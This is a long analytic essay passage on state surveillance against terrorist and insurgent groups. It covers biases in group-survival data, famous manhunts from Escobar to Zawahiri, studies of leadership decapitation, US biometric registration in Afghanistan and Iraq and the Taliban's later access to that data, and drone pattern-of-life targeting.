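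Suttmoeller and colleagues compared 275 of the longer-lived groups with 135 that ended sooner. Police had intervened against 30% of the longer-lived groups but only 17% of the others. The researchers suggest that many short-lived groups never did enough to attract attention, or that police pressure hardened some groups' members against a common enemy.

The first explanation may be enough. If police acted against 10% of groups every year, and this had no effect on survival, they would have acted against 10% of groups that lasted one year and 47% of those that lasted six. The comparison therefore cannot show that police pressure prolonged a group's life. It does support the researchers' more modest conclusion that most of these groups fail without police action, which makes a group's short life weak evidence of effective surveillance.

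### The groups missing from the records

A database of attacks omits any group that police break up before its first attack. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, tried to fill this gap with court records and other public sources. He found 35 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. Of these, 28 ended in arrests and seven in an attempted or completed attack, so a list of attacks would have missed four-fifths of them.

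Court papers rarely give the day a plot began. For 30 of the plots, Kaplan could set an earliest and a latest plausible starting date, and he treated every date between them as equally likely. He estimated that plots lasted 270 days on average and that 95% lasted between 33 and 750 days. On his fitted curve, about a quarter lasted more than a year. The risk of ending rose from about 2% in the first month to 15% in the twelfth, whereas organisations in the larger data sets faced their greatest risk at the start. This rise is partly a result of the type of curve Kaplan chose, but it is plausible because a plot nearing its attack either goes ahead or gives the police more to notice.

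The length of a plot is also a poor measure of how long it stayed secret. In August 2006 Mohamad Shnewer, one of a group planning to attack soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, drove around the base with an FBI informant to look for targets. The plot continued for almost nine months after that, until the arrests in May 2007.

Better surveillance could make groups in an attack database appear to live longer. Suppose 100 groups form, police break up 20 before they attack, and half of the other 80 end within a year of their first attack. The database would show a first-year survival rate of 50%. Now suppose police instead break up 70 of the 100 before they attack, mostly the careless ones, and 12 of the remaining 30 end within a year of their first attack. The recorded rate would rise to 60%, although the number of groups that lasted a year after their first attack would fall from 40 to 18.

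In a study of jihadism in Europe, *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) found that common methods of predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not solve the problem. START (2017), the research consortium behind the GTD, analysed 121 jihadist plots against the United States and 314 in allied countries, including those that failed or that the authorities foiled. Even lists of plots omit those that nobody discovered. Kaplan also left out plots that fizzled out on their own.

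Some groups leave almost no record. Suttmoeller and colleagues replaced 31 of the groups they first selected because they could find no information about them. Blomberg and colleagues excluded from their analysis the many attacks in ITERATE with no known perpetrator. They found similar general patterns in the attacks with and without a named group, but this comparison cannot show how long the unnamed groups lasted.

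Researchers also disagree about when a group has ended. Blomberg and colleagues counted a group as ended when it stopped attacking, even if its members were still alive and loyal to it. Suttmoeller and colleagues did so only after five years without any public sign of the group. Gaibulloev and Sandler object that ETA, the Basque separatist group, and Shining Path, the Peruvian Maoist group, both suspended their attacks for a year or more without disbanding. Some earlier studies counted such groups as new when they returned, and so recorded one long-lived group as two shorter-lived ones.

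Gaibulloev and Sandler avoided this problem by using the end dates that Jones and Libicki had assigned. But Jones and Libicki counted a group as ended when it splintered, even if its members were still at large and carried on under new names.

### Strong states, weak states and democracies

Several studies have compared how long groups last in strong and weak states. Just Security's *Terrorism and the Threat of Weak States* defines a strong state as one that can police its territory, enforce its rules and give its citizens basic security. *Do Failed or Weak States Favor Resident Terrorist Groups' Survival?* uses two measures of state failure and finds that groups in weaker states survive longer, a result that held up with different measures and samples. *Are Resident Terrorist Groups Productive in Weak States?* finds that groups in weak states also carried out more attacks between 1970 and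 2016, so inactivity alone does not explain their longer survival.

The evidence on democracy is less settled. Gaibulloev and Sandler found that groups tended to last longer in more democratic countries, and suggested that legal limits on the authorities protect the groups. The effect appeared in only some of their models, and it disappeared when they excluded groups that had won or entered politics. They also note that Young and Dugan reached a contrary result. Even if groups clearly lasted longer in democracies, that would not show how much surveillance mattered. Dictatorships also imprison opponents without fair trials, and they censor news of attacks, which may keep some groups out of the databases.

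Gaibulloev and Sandler had no direct measure of counterterrorist effort, so they used military spending as a rough substitute. At first, higher spending appeared to help groups survive. This could reflect a public backlash against brutal methods, but governments may also spend more because they face stubborn enemies. The effect vanished when they used the previous year's spending. When they also excluded groups that had won or entered politics, groups ended sooner where spending was higher. Spending on public order had no clear effect, but many countries had not reported it.

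None of these comparisons measures how many calls a government could intercept, how many faces it could recognise or how well its agencies shared what they knew. A weak state may fail to destroy a group because it cannot find its members, or because it knows where they are but cannot send police there.

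## Hunting leaders through their communications, 1993 to 2022

Histories of individual manhunts describe how a government found its target, which databases of terrorist groups seldom record. The most detailed histories are about famous leaders. Pablo Escobar, Dzhokhar Dudayev, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, Osama bin Laden and Ayman al-Zawahiri were all hunted by states with advanced means of intercepting communications, and all five died when their pursuers found them.

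### How the hunts ended

Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cocaine cartel, escaped from prison in July 1992 and stayed free for 16 months. As Mark Bowden recounts in *Killing Pablo* (2001), a Colombian police unit hunted him with American help by tracking his radio-telephone calls. Vigilantes backed by his rivals murdered his associates, which left him with few people to rely on. In late November 1993 his wife and children flew to Germany, which refused to admit them. The Colombian government then put them in a guarded hotel in Bogotá, so the police knew whom he would call and where. On 2 December he talked to his son for longer than usual. A direction-finding team traced the call to a street in Medellín, an officer saw him at a window, and the police shot him as he fled across a roof.

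Dudayev led Chechnya's fight for independence from Russia and died on 21 April 1996, 16 months after Russian troops invaded. In the usual account, Russian aircraft homed in on his satellite phone while he was talking to a politician in Moscow. The Russians had apparently come close to killing him before. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) describes a plot in which agents hid explosives in the car of a driver who was due to take Dudayev to a conference, but Dudayev's plans changed and he travelled with someone else. Johnston dates this plot to July 1996, which must be wrong because Dudayev died in April.

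Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, evaded American forces for about three years after the 2003 invasion. An American interrogator who writes as Matthew Alexander says that a prisoner named Zarqawi's spiritual adviser and explained how the two men arranged to meet. Drones followed the adviser to a house near Baqubah, and an American jet bombed it on 7 June 2006.

Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy and successor, survived for almost 21 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American officials later said that they had been watching a network that supported him, and that in 2022 they learned that his wife, his daughter and her children had moved to a house in Kabul. They then identified him there. They never saw him leave, but he often spent time on the balcony. This gave them a pattern of life, a record of routine that can be used to identify or locate someone. A drone killed him on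 the balcony on 31 July.

| Leader | Time evading capture | Contact that exposed him | Role of signals | Role of human sources and detainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar | 16 months | Phone calls to his son | Decisive on the last day | Informers helped to break up his organisation |
| Dudayev | 16 months | Satellite phone call to Moscow | Apparently decisive | Not publicly known |
| Zarqawi | About 3 years | Meetings with his adviser | Secondary to detainees and drone video | Detainees identified the adviser |
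| Bin Laden | Nearly 10 years | A courier who lived in his compound | Probably helped to trace the courier | Helped to identify the courier, but how much is disputed |
| Zawahiri | Nearly 21 years | His family | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

All five men were found through someone they were unwilling or unable to cut off. The two who talked on the phone lasted 16 months each, and the three who relied on personal contact lasted longer. This fits the idea that electronic silence protects a fugitive, but the men's circumstances also differed. Dudayev was running a war, and Zawahiri ended up in Kabul, where the Taliban rulers were unlikely to hand him over.

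The list is also biased, because these hunts are famous partly for having succeeded, so it cannot show how many leaders were never found. The United States offered a $10 million reward for Mullah Omar, the founder of the Taliban, but he apparently died of illness in 2013, more than eleven years after he went into hiding. The Taliban concealed his death for two years.

### How bin Laden stayed hidden

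The fullest account of bin Laden's life in hiding is the report of the Abbottabad Commission, a Pakistani inquiry that interviewed 201 witnesses. Al Jazeera published a leaked copy in July 2013. In *The bin Laden report*, the analyst Michael Kugelman told DW that Pakistan's foreign ministry had confirmed it was genuine. Tankel (2013), in *Unpacking the Abbotabad Commission Report*, judged it imperfect but refreshingly honest. The commission's report is much stronger on how bin Laden lived than on how the CIA found him, since the CIA would not have explained its methods to a Pakistani inquiry.

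According to ABC News' *Leaked Osama Bin Laden Report Accuses Pakistani Officials of 'Gross Incompetence'* (2013), bin Laden spent nine years in Pakistan, the last six in a compound in Abbottabad, less than a mile from a military academy. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that he had no phone line or internet connection there or in his earlier homes in Swat and Haripur. He followed the news through a satellite dish, which receives broadcasts but, unlike an SOE operator's radio, transmits no signal that a listening station could intercept.

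Two brothers lived in the compound with their families, ran errands and dealt with the outside world. One was the courier known as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, and the other was called Ibrar. They made their calls from public phones in cities at least an hour's drive away. Al-Kuwaiti had bought the land with a fake identity card and supervised the building of the house, which was laid out so that even Ibrar's children could not see bin Laden. When bin Laden walked in the grounds, he wore a cowboy hat to hide his face from neighbours and satellites.

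Bin Laden's precautions only partly explain his survival. When a policeman stopped his car for speeding in Swat, where he was then living, al-Kuwaiti quickly settled the matter. The Commission blamed the failure to find him on negligence and incompetence at almost every level of the Pakistani government. Brookings' *Pakistan's Osama bin Laden Report* interprets the findings as clearing the authorities of complicity, although the Commission did not entirely rule out help from individuals outside the formal chain of command. In a country with more diligent officials, a similar house might have been discovered in less than six years.

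### What isolation cost him

Bin Laden ran al-Qaeda by letter. He or his family typed the letters on a computer with no internet connection, and couriers carried them out on small storage devices. If a letter took a month in each direction, he could give an order and read the reply only six times a year, and a distant branch might make several more mistakes before he learned of the first.

The Americans took a large collection of files from the house, and the first 17 documents they released date from September 2006 to April 2011, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Description of the Abbottabad Documents Provided to the CTC*. *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues, 2012) found that bin Laden was struggling to influence the regional groups that used al-Qaeda's name. He denounced Western governments and their Muslim allies in public, but his private letters complained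 about the harm his fellow jihadists were doing to Muslims and urged them to stop domestic attacks. Some affiliates did not consult him, and others were unwilling to follow his directions.

Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), came to almost the opposite view, relying on early press reports about the captured files to argue that bin Laden was still very much in charge and closely involved in planning attacks. The two accounts are partly compatible, because bin Laden could have sent out detailed plans that few people carried out. He also kept some authority. When the Somali group al-Shabaab asked for a formal union with al-Qaeda in 2010, he refused, and Zawahiri announced the union in 2012, after bin Laden's death. But American officials chose the first 17 documents to release, so those documents may not be typical of the whole collection.

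### How the courier led to the house

In one letter, bin Laden argued that a careful man who took his mission seriously could avoid human error. But bin Laden's safety also depended on how many people already knew his courier, al-Kuwaiti, which neither man could change. According to Brookings, al-Kuwaiti was a Pakistani Pashtun raised in Kuwait who spoke fluent Arabic and Pashto and had worked with bin Laden on the attacks of 2001. This background made him unusually useful and trustworthy, but it also meant that al-Qaeda members captured after 2001 could tell interrogators about him.

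How much those prisoners contributed is still disputed. In 2014 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the CIA had collected important information on al-Kuwaiti from other sources before it learned about him from prisoners. The committee also found that Hassan Ghul gave the most accurate information of any detainee, and did so before the CIA used its harshest methods on him. The CIA maintained that prisoners subjected to those methods had helped it recognise the courier's importance. Both the committee and the CIA had a stake in the dispute because it was also about whether torture had worked.

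In 2010 the CIA traced al-Kuwaiti to Abbottabad. In most published accounts, an intercepted phone led to him, and agents on the ground then followed his car. Brookings describes the house they found as three storeys high, behind an 18-foot wall topped with barbed wire, with screens blocking the view inside and no phone or internet connection.

The house's lack of phone and internet service mattered only because the courier had already drawn attention to it. If one large house in twenty had neither, a search of 10,000 large houses would find 500. But if the courier's presence made it 10% likely that bin Laden was living in this one, the missing connections would raise the probability to about 69%, since he would certainly have avoided both. Analysts watched a man walking in the courtyard but never got a clear picture of his face. Their estimates of the chance that he was bin Laden reportedly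 ranged from about 40% to 95%. President Barack Obama ordered the raid despite this uncertainty, and American commandos killed bin Laden on 2 May 2011.

Captured letters show that by January 2011 the two brothers were worn out and wanted to leave, so bin Laden would have to find new people to trust. If the CIA had taken another year, it might have traced al-Kuwaiti to a house that bin Laden had already left.

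Some writers have disputed the official story that the CIA found Osama bin Laden through his courier. The Indonesian militant Umar Patek was arrested in Abbottabad in January 2011, and emptywheel's *Did Umar Patek Lead the US to Osama bin Laden?* uses this to question that story. Patek could have strengthened the CIA's suspicions, but he cannot have started them if the agency had found the house in 2010. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 2015 that a former Pakistani intelligence officer had sold bin Laden's location, which American officials denied. The courier story has better public evidence, but an intelligence service that did have such an informer would have good reason to credit its own analysts instead.

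### What losing a leader does to a group

Scholars call killing or capturing a group's leaders decapitation, and three of the main studies of it disagree. The political scientist Jenna Jordan summarised her 2009 study in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, written soon after the raid that killed him. The other two studies, one by Price and one by Johnston, appeared in the same issue of a journal in 2012.

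| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 298 cases, 1945–2004 | Groups that never lost a leader | 53% of groups that lost a leader collapsed, against 70% of the others |
| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | Groups that had not lost a leader | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns, 1975–2003 | Attempts that failed | When an attempt succeeded, the war was 27 percentage points likelier to end that year, and a government victory 32 points likelier |

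Jordan concluded that removing leaders was ineffective and sometimes counterproductive, especially against large, old or religious groups. But her comparison has the same bias that made police pressure seem to help American far-right groups last longer, because a group that lasts longer has more time to lose a leader. Suppose that every year each surviving group has a 10% chance of losing its leader and then a 20% chance of ending, whether or not it has lost one. After ten years, 94% of the groups that never lost a leader will have ended, but only 80% of those that did, a gap close to the one Jordan found.

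Price's statistical model reduces this problem by accounting for when each loss happened. He also left out most minor groups by including only those with at least four attacks and one death. Groups that end after one or two attacks rarely last long enough to lose a leader, so including them raises the failure rate among groups that kept theirs. Even the raw percentages in Price's data show the opposite of Jordan's, since 71% of the groups that lost a leader had ended, compared with 58% of the rest.

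Price's multiplier makes the effect of losing a leader sound larger than it is. A group with a 3% chance of ending in a given year would have a chance of between 11% and 20% after losing its leader. Only 30% of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years. The effect also shrinks as groups age. By Price's formula, the loss makes a new group almost nine times as likely to end, a ten-year-old group about four times as likely, and a twenty-year-old group twice as likely. He says there may be no effect by about twenty years, presumably because the estimate is so uncertain by then.

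Price also found that groups were more likely to end after a leader resigned or was forced out. He infers that governments could damage groups by encouraging splits, but leaders may leave because their group is already failing. Deaths from illness or accident are a better test, since they have little to do with a group's prospects. Groups were 2.5 times as likely to end after such deaths, although he had few cases and the result was only weakly significant.

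Johnston came closest to an experiment by comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones. Governments may go after leaders when they are already winning, which would make the killings look more useful than they are, but he reasoned that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Of the 118 attempts Johnston found, 46 succeeded. Successful and failed attempts took place in countries with similar wealth, levels of democracy and distance to the fighting, though the countries where attempts succeeded tended to have larger populations.

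Luck is not the only difference between successful and failed attempts, which weakens the comparison. Raids succeeded 64% of the time and bombs 29%, and a government with a good informer is more likely to manage a raid. Having such an informer may also be a sign that the group is falling apart. Johnston's results held when he allowed for the type of attempt, but he had no direct measure of how far the government had penetrated the group. The estimates are also imprecise. The 27-point effect on wars ending could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 43 points.

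Jordan objected in *Article Review 15* (2012) that Johnston had studied insurgents, whereas she and Price had studied terrorist groups, and the two categories only partly overlap. Johnston and Price also counted only top leaders, while American strikes were hitting many lower-ranking people. Johnston's data stop in 2003, before many killings that failed to destroy a group. Price thought it unfair to judge decapitation by whether a group ended within two years, as Jordan had. Jordan replied that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have caused it.

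Jordan and Price also disagree about which groups are vulnerable. Jordan found that groups with more than 500 members usually survived the loss of a leader, while Price found that size made no difference. Religious groups survived more often than most in Jordan's study, but in Price's they were almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader. Jordan later expanded her data to more than 1,000 cases involving 180 groups, and still argued that bureaucracy, popular support and ideology help a group to survive.

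None of the theories neatly fits what happened after the five manhunts. Price cites Escobar's death as evidence that removing leaders does little to the drug trade, because profits make it easy to recruit replacements. The war in Chechnya ended the year Dudayev died, but only after his fighters had recaptured the capital, Grozny, and Russia had agreed to withdraw. A study based only on whether wars ended would classify that as a success for removing leaders. Al-Qaeda took six weeks to name Zawahiri as bin Laden's successor, and a year after Zawahiri's death it had not publicly named a successor to him.

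Zarqawi's group adapted most thoroughly. In Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* (2021), Craig Whiteside, a specialist on the Islamic State, argues that Zarqawi's death pushed the group to set rules for choosing leaders and to reorganise as the Islamic State of Iraq. He calls it the clearest case he knows of a killing that backfired, though nobody can say how the group would have fared under Zarqawi. Its later leaders were little-known men whose authority came from the post they held. After American forces killed one of them, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in 2019, the group announced a new caliph under an assumed name and told its followers almost nothing else about him. The United States later published the new caliph's real identity and details of his behaviour as a prisoner.

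## Fingerprint and iris registration in Iraq and Afghanistan, from 2003

Those manhunts were for famous leaders, and the pursuers knew their names and usually their faces. American troops in Afghanistan, and in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, didn't know the names or faces of most of the people fighting them. Insurgents wore no uniform, and forged papers could get them through a checkpoint or into a job on a military base. The US military turned to biometric registration, recording fingerprints, irises and faces across the population so that soldiers could recognise people later.

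Brookings' *The enduring risks posed by biometric identification systems* traces the registration equipment to Kosovo in 2001, where American forces wanted to keep anyone judged unsuitable at one base from getting work at another. They used the Biometrics Automated Toolset (BAT), a laptop with its own software, a fingerprint reader, an iris scanner and a camera. The Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment (HIIDE), introduced in 2005, put the same sensors into one portable device. By 2007 troops in Iraq were using it to check police recruits. It marked people in its records green for friendly or red for a possible threat.

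Some villagers volunteered to register, but others had little choice because soldiers had detained them after an attack, or because they wanted a job or needed to pass a checkpoint. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington, dates the start of serious collection in Afghanistan to 2006. It cites the journalist Annie Jacobsen, who reported that the Pentagon wanted to register 80% of Afghans.

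### How a scan became a match

*Defense Biometrics* (2012) is the best description of the process. It is an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for the US Congress, and it covers Afghanistan, where American forces had more than 7,000 collection devices.

Soldiers scanned a person's fingers and eyes with a device that compared the scans with a watch list stored in its memory. The list for Afghanistan had more than 33,000 names, sorted into five levels. Depending on the level, soldiers were to detain the person, question them, keep them off bases, bar them from jobs and training, or track their movements and contacts. Units usually updated the list every week, but those on long missions could fall behind.

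Back at base, the soldier connected the device to a network of about 150 servers, which copied the new record from one to the next until it reached West Virginia. There the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), the Pentagon's central database, compared it with every record it held. ABIS took an average of 22 minutes to find a match and send the result back. The record took from less than a day to more than 15 days to reach ABIS, though the designers had specified four hours.

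Soldiers could not hold everyone at a checkpoint for two weeks. If the list on the device did not include an insurgent, soldiers let him go, and GAO warned that troops might not stop him again for months or years, if ever. Special operations forces sent their scans by satellite and could get an answer in two to seven minutes, but they collected only about 2% of the records.

### Prints from bombs

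ABIS also held unidentified fingerprints that investigators had lifted from bombs and weapons caches. An examiner marked up each print by hand, the database returned a list of candidates, and an examiner decided whether any of them was the source. A match therefore depended on human judgement and could be wrong. The FBI had used much the same procedure when it wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid bombing.

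In one case that GAO describes, troops enrolled an Afghan man in March 2009. Two years later, ABIS matched him to fingerprints from a piece of evidence. Investigators then had a suspect but did not know where he was. He next appeared in the records in November 2011, when he enrolled voluntarily as a local hire.

Sometimes the military had a suspect's fingerprints before it knew who he was. In July 2011 special operations forces enrolled a man whose fingerprints matched 120 stored prints from 34 bomb incidents. The *Annual Report FY11* of the Biometrics Identity Management Agency, the Pentagon office that ran ABIS, presents the match as a major success, and the man was in custody by the time the report came out. But the military had collected his prints from one incident after another and could not name him until someone scanned his hands.

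Most prints produced no match, at least at first. In the year to September 2011 the agency received about 64,700 prints and made about 4,600 matches, of which 2,100 involved evidence from bombs. More than 200,000 prints remained unsolved.

### What registration achieved

The main published counts come from the 2012 audit, the agency's annual report and a later GAO audit of both biometrics and forensics. Defense One's *GAO Finds Pentagon Still Struggling with Biometrics* (2017) also gives the number of people placed on the watch list.

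| Area and period | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2004–2011 | Enrolments, including repeats | over 1.6 million |
| Afghanistan, 2004–2011 | People enrolled | over 1.1 million |
| Afghanistan, 2004–2011 | Known enemy combatants identified | about 3,000 |
| All operations, to September 2011 | Records submitted to ABIS | 6.4 million |
| All operations, 2008–2017 | People placed on the watch list | 213,000 |
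| All operations, 2008–2017 | People denied access to bases | 92,000 |
| All operations, 2008–2017 | People captured or killed | 1,700 |

These documents have no separate total for Iraq, which presumably supplied much of the 4.8 million records from outside Afghanistan.

In Afghanistan, the military identified about one known combatant for every 370 people it enrolled. Across all operations, it turned 54 people away from bases for each one it captured or killed, so the system served mainly to vet staff and visitors. This probably saved lives, since an infiltrator inside a base could do great harm, but most of the people turned away remained free.

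The number captured or killed is small compared with the size of a large insurgency. If all 1,700 had belonged to one movement with 25,000 fighters, registration and forensics would have added less than one percentage point to the average fighter's yearly risk of capture or death over the nine years. A bomb-maker who left prints at dozens of sites would have faced a much higher risk.

The evidence for a wider effect consists of official counts and anecdotes. David Pendall and Cal Sieg wrote in a US military journal in 2014 that biometric operations had "major impacts" on insurgents' ability to keep their leaders and cells in place, but the passage quoted by the National Security Archive contains no measurement. A Department of Defense budget document describes a project to assess how well biometrics worked in Afghanistan and calculate the return on investment. The Pentagon gave the project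 $650,000 in 2011 and $400,000 in 2012, but the budget entry includes no results.

A convincing test would compare attacks, or the survival of insurgent cells, in similar districts where soldiers registered people at different times. Without one, it is hard to know how many of the 1,700 people would have been caught or killed anyway. The counts could also understate the effect, because they omit anyone who gave up fighting for fear of leaving a fingerprint.

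Even in the agency's own success stories, much depended on what happened after a match. American forces detained and enrolled two suspects in a raid in November 2010. On 25 December they detained the same men in another raid, and ABIS linked the two events. The men had evidently gone free in between, and their watch-list status only kept them off bases and out of jobs and training. In April 2011 more than 475 inmates, many of them Taliban, escaped through a tunnel from a prison in Kandahar. Days later about 400 were still at large. The authorities had recaptured 75, many with the help of biometric records, including one who was trying to join the security forces.

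### Who slipped through

A scanner could recognise only people who were already on file. The 1.1 million Afghans enrolled by 2011 were about 4% of a population of around 30 million. If nearly all of them were adult men, who made up perhaps a quarter of the population, the military had registered about 15% of the men it might have to fight. By 2021 ABIS held records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, still far below the reported goal of 80% of the population.

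Registration was inconsistent from the start. GAO's *Defense Management* (2008) found that the Pentagon had rules for collecting biometrics from detainees and at base gates in Iraq, but none for people whom troops met in the field. Some units therefore scanned irises and others took fingerprints, as Route Fifty's *Gaps in biometric data sharing leave U.S. open to attack* (2008) reports. If one unit had scanned only a man's irises and another had taken only his fingerprints, the database could not match the two records.

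In 2011 Army officials working on the Afghan watch list found about 4,000 sets of biometrics that had become separated from their names, and 1,800 were still separated that October. Nobody had clear responsibility for the data as it moved from the soldier's laptop to West Virginia. Commanders often sent the wrong people for training, such as drivers instead of military police, and the Marines once assigned musicians to biometric work. Mountains blocked the wireless links that could have sped up matching, and the Army estimated that covering the country with towers would cost about $300 million.

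Because these gaps multiply, a checkpoint scan could miss most insurgents. Suppose soldiers had enrolled half of the insurgents in a district, analysts had put half of those on the watch list, and 88% of the list's records were intact. A scan would then flag only about 22% of the insurgents who passed through. Repeated stops would not solve this, because a man with no incriminating record would pass every time until new evidence tied him to an attack.

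The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, almost 17 years after American forces began registering Afghans. The scanners did identify some individuals, but the Taliban could replace the men they lost, and the watch list was useful only while somebody was there to stop people and arrest them. The Germans had a similar problem in the occupied Soviet Union, where they could pick up the partisans' radio signals with direction-finders but could not reach the partisans.

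### Taliban scanners at roadblocks

The Taliban reportedly began using biometrics well before they won the war. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, cites press reports that in 2016 and 2017 Taliban fighters scanned bus passengers and executed those they identified as members of the security forces. Brookings says that in 2016 the fighters used the Afghan government's biometric system.

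Both accounts are second-hand, and neither explains how the fighters got access to the records. A scanner can identify a stranger only if it has stored data or a connection to a database, so the fighters would have needed a device with records already on it or help from someone in the government. Alternatively, they might have used a scanner without useful data to frighten passengers into confessing.

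### What the Taliban captured in 2021

Reports in 2021 often conflated data from captured scanners, Afghan government databases and the American database in West Virginia. Human Rights Watch examined six systems and found that the Taliban's access to them varied or was unknown.

| Data | What it contained | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| HIIDE scanners | Profiles of people, including which US agency they worked for (each device could store at least several thousand) | The Taliban seized some devices |
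| National identity system (e-Tazkira) | Fingerprints, irises, family, ethnicity and profession | Passed to the Taliban government |
| Army and police pay system, linked to the police and army biometric database | Addresses, relatives and the people who vouched for each recruit | Accounts conflict |
| Intelligence service payroll | Staff records | A former official said the Taliban had it, but Human Rights Watch could not verify this |
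| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' fingerprints, addresses and cars | Judges believed that the Taliban had it |
| ABIS | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | The main database remained in the United States |

The Intercept reported in August 2021 that the Taliban had captured scanners, citing a special operations official and three former military personnel. None could say how much data the Taliban had obtained. One thought that the Taliban lacked the equipment to extract it but that Pakistan's intelligence service could help. The designers had made the devices easy to use without an internet connection, so soldiers could carry many records with them. According to Brookings, the military also kept the data below the level at which encryption was mandatory, which left little to stop anyone who captured a device from reading it.

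The army and police pay system was potentially more dangerous than any scanner, because it listed soldiers' relatives and where they lived. One former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to it. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that they did not, citing technology officers in the ministries and a senior employee of the company that ran the system. Those sources said staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and they believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country. Neither the US government nor the company gave Human Rights Watch a substantive answer.

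The United States still had ABIS and used it to screen Afghan evacuees, but its agencies had trouble sharing records. According to Nextgov's *U.S. May Have Allowed 'Known or Suspected Terrorists' to Go Undetected* (2022), border officials first checked evacuees against a Homeland Security database that lacked some of the military's data. Agreements with foreign partners also barred the Pentagon from sharing some records with other agencies.

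### The commander who did not match

In early November 2021 Taliban forces stormed the house of a former military commander at night and held him for 12 days. They took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a HIIDE, which he recognised from his own service. He told Human Rights Watch that they had promised to kill him if the scan confirmed he had been in the military. The scan found no match, and they let him go.

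Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* suggests that the search may have failed because someone had prevented misuse of the data. That would fit the claim that the Americans removed the servers, but one failed scan is weak evidence. The device may have held records from another district, or the scan may have been poor. The case does show that the Taliban had a scanner and were trying to use it to find former soldiers.

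Taliban officials arrested a judge in Bamiyan when he tried to renew his passport, and members of a Telegram group for Afghan judges said his fingerprints had helped to identify him. This is the closest case to a successful match in Human Rights Watch's account, but it too is second-hand. Another judge, whose mother's house the Taliban searched, thought they had found the address in the Supreme Court payroll. She believed it appeared nowhere else, though neighbours or relatives could also have known it.

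Some Afghans had protected themselves years earlier by giving false information. A former deputy commander had registered for his national identity card as a farmer, and five of the six judges interviewed had hidden their profession. They had thought the Taliban might one day get hold of the register.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 an anonymous caseworker who had helped hundreds of Afghans told British MPs that the main biometrics database went down as Kabul fell, and that someone remotely deleted payroll records about three weeks later. The testimony, in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), supports the view that the Taliban did not get all the data. Its timing differs from the account of staff who lost access before Kabul fell, though the two may concern different systems. The caseworker also said that lie-detector results survived on another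 server, and that the Taliban took two years to piece together what they had.

No public record confirms the deletions, and the caseworker had a reason to stress them. The MPs were investigating a leak from Britain's Ministry of Defence, which would matter more if the Taliban had no other list. In February 2022 an employee had sent out a spreadsheet that seemed to cover about 150 applicants for relocation but held the details of around 19,000. Anyone who received a copy could read it without a scanner. The committee later called the breach a foreseeable systemic failure, according to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*.

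Attacks on former members of the security forces have continued. Research by Lighthouse Reports and The Independent found that more than 100 had been killed since 2023. From July to September 2026, the UN mission in Afghanistan documented four killings and at least 14 arbitrary arrests of former soldiers, according to Afghan Paper's Persian-language news report *قتل و بازداشت نظامیان پیشین همچنان ادامه دارد* (2026). The mission recorded 443 arbitrary arrests and detentions of all kinds in the same quarter, according to Outlook India's *What Did UNAMA’s Afghanistan Rights Report Find* (2026).

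These reports do not link the killings to biometric data. Unidentified gunmen shot one man in Khost ten days after he returned from the United States, and another in Paktika about three weeks after he returned from Iran. A neighbour who noticed their return could have informed on them. The former commander had also seen Taliban fighters at checkpoints checking people against lists of names and photographs, which requires no fingerprint database.

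The Taliban also now run a much larger register than the one the Americans built. *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Afghanistan had issued 18.3 million electronic identity cards by October 2026, about seven times the number of people in Afghanistan known to be in ABIS. The card system alone would not expose an officer who had registered as a farmer. But if the Taliban have a surviving military file with his fingerprints, they could match it to his card record and learn his real profession and who his relatives are.

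## Drone surveillance and night raids against insurgent networks, 2004 to 2018

Fingerprint scanners could identify people only after soldiers had stopped them, but with drones American forces could watch people they had never met for days at a time and attack them without warning. In Iraq, special operations troops watched houses by drone and then raided them, usually at night. In Pakistan's tribal areas, where the United States had no ground force, the CIA fired missiles from the drones.

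### How observation produced a target

Phone metadata let analysts link and locate handsets but not see who was holding them, so they combined it with video from drones. A drone could follow a man from his house to a meeting, though its camera seldom revealed his name. If a handset in touch with a known bomb-maker moved along the same road at the same time as a particular car, analysts could work out that it belonged to the man in the car. After days or weeks they had his pattern of life, including where he slept and whom he visited.

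Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), think American forces probably kept watching some militants they had already identified, hoping that their routines would lead to others. But each extra day they risked losing the target. Cloud could hide him, commanders elsewhere might need the drone, and the crew of an unarmed drone had to wait for another aircraft to carry out the strike. Keeping one drone overhead around the clock took about four aircraft, so commanders could watch only a small part of a large network at once.

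Some men were much easier to find. In Mark Mazzetti's account, retold by the political scientist Christine Fair, the first drone strike in Pakistan's tribal areas killed the Pakistani militant Nek Mohammad in June 2004 while he was talking on a satellite phone.

### The raid cycle in Iraq

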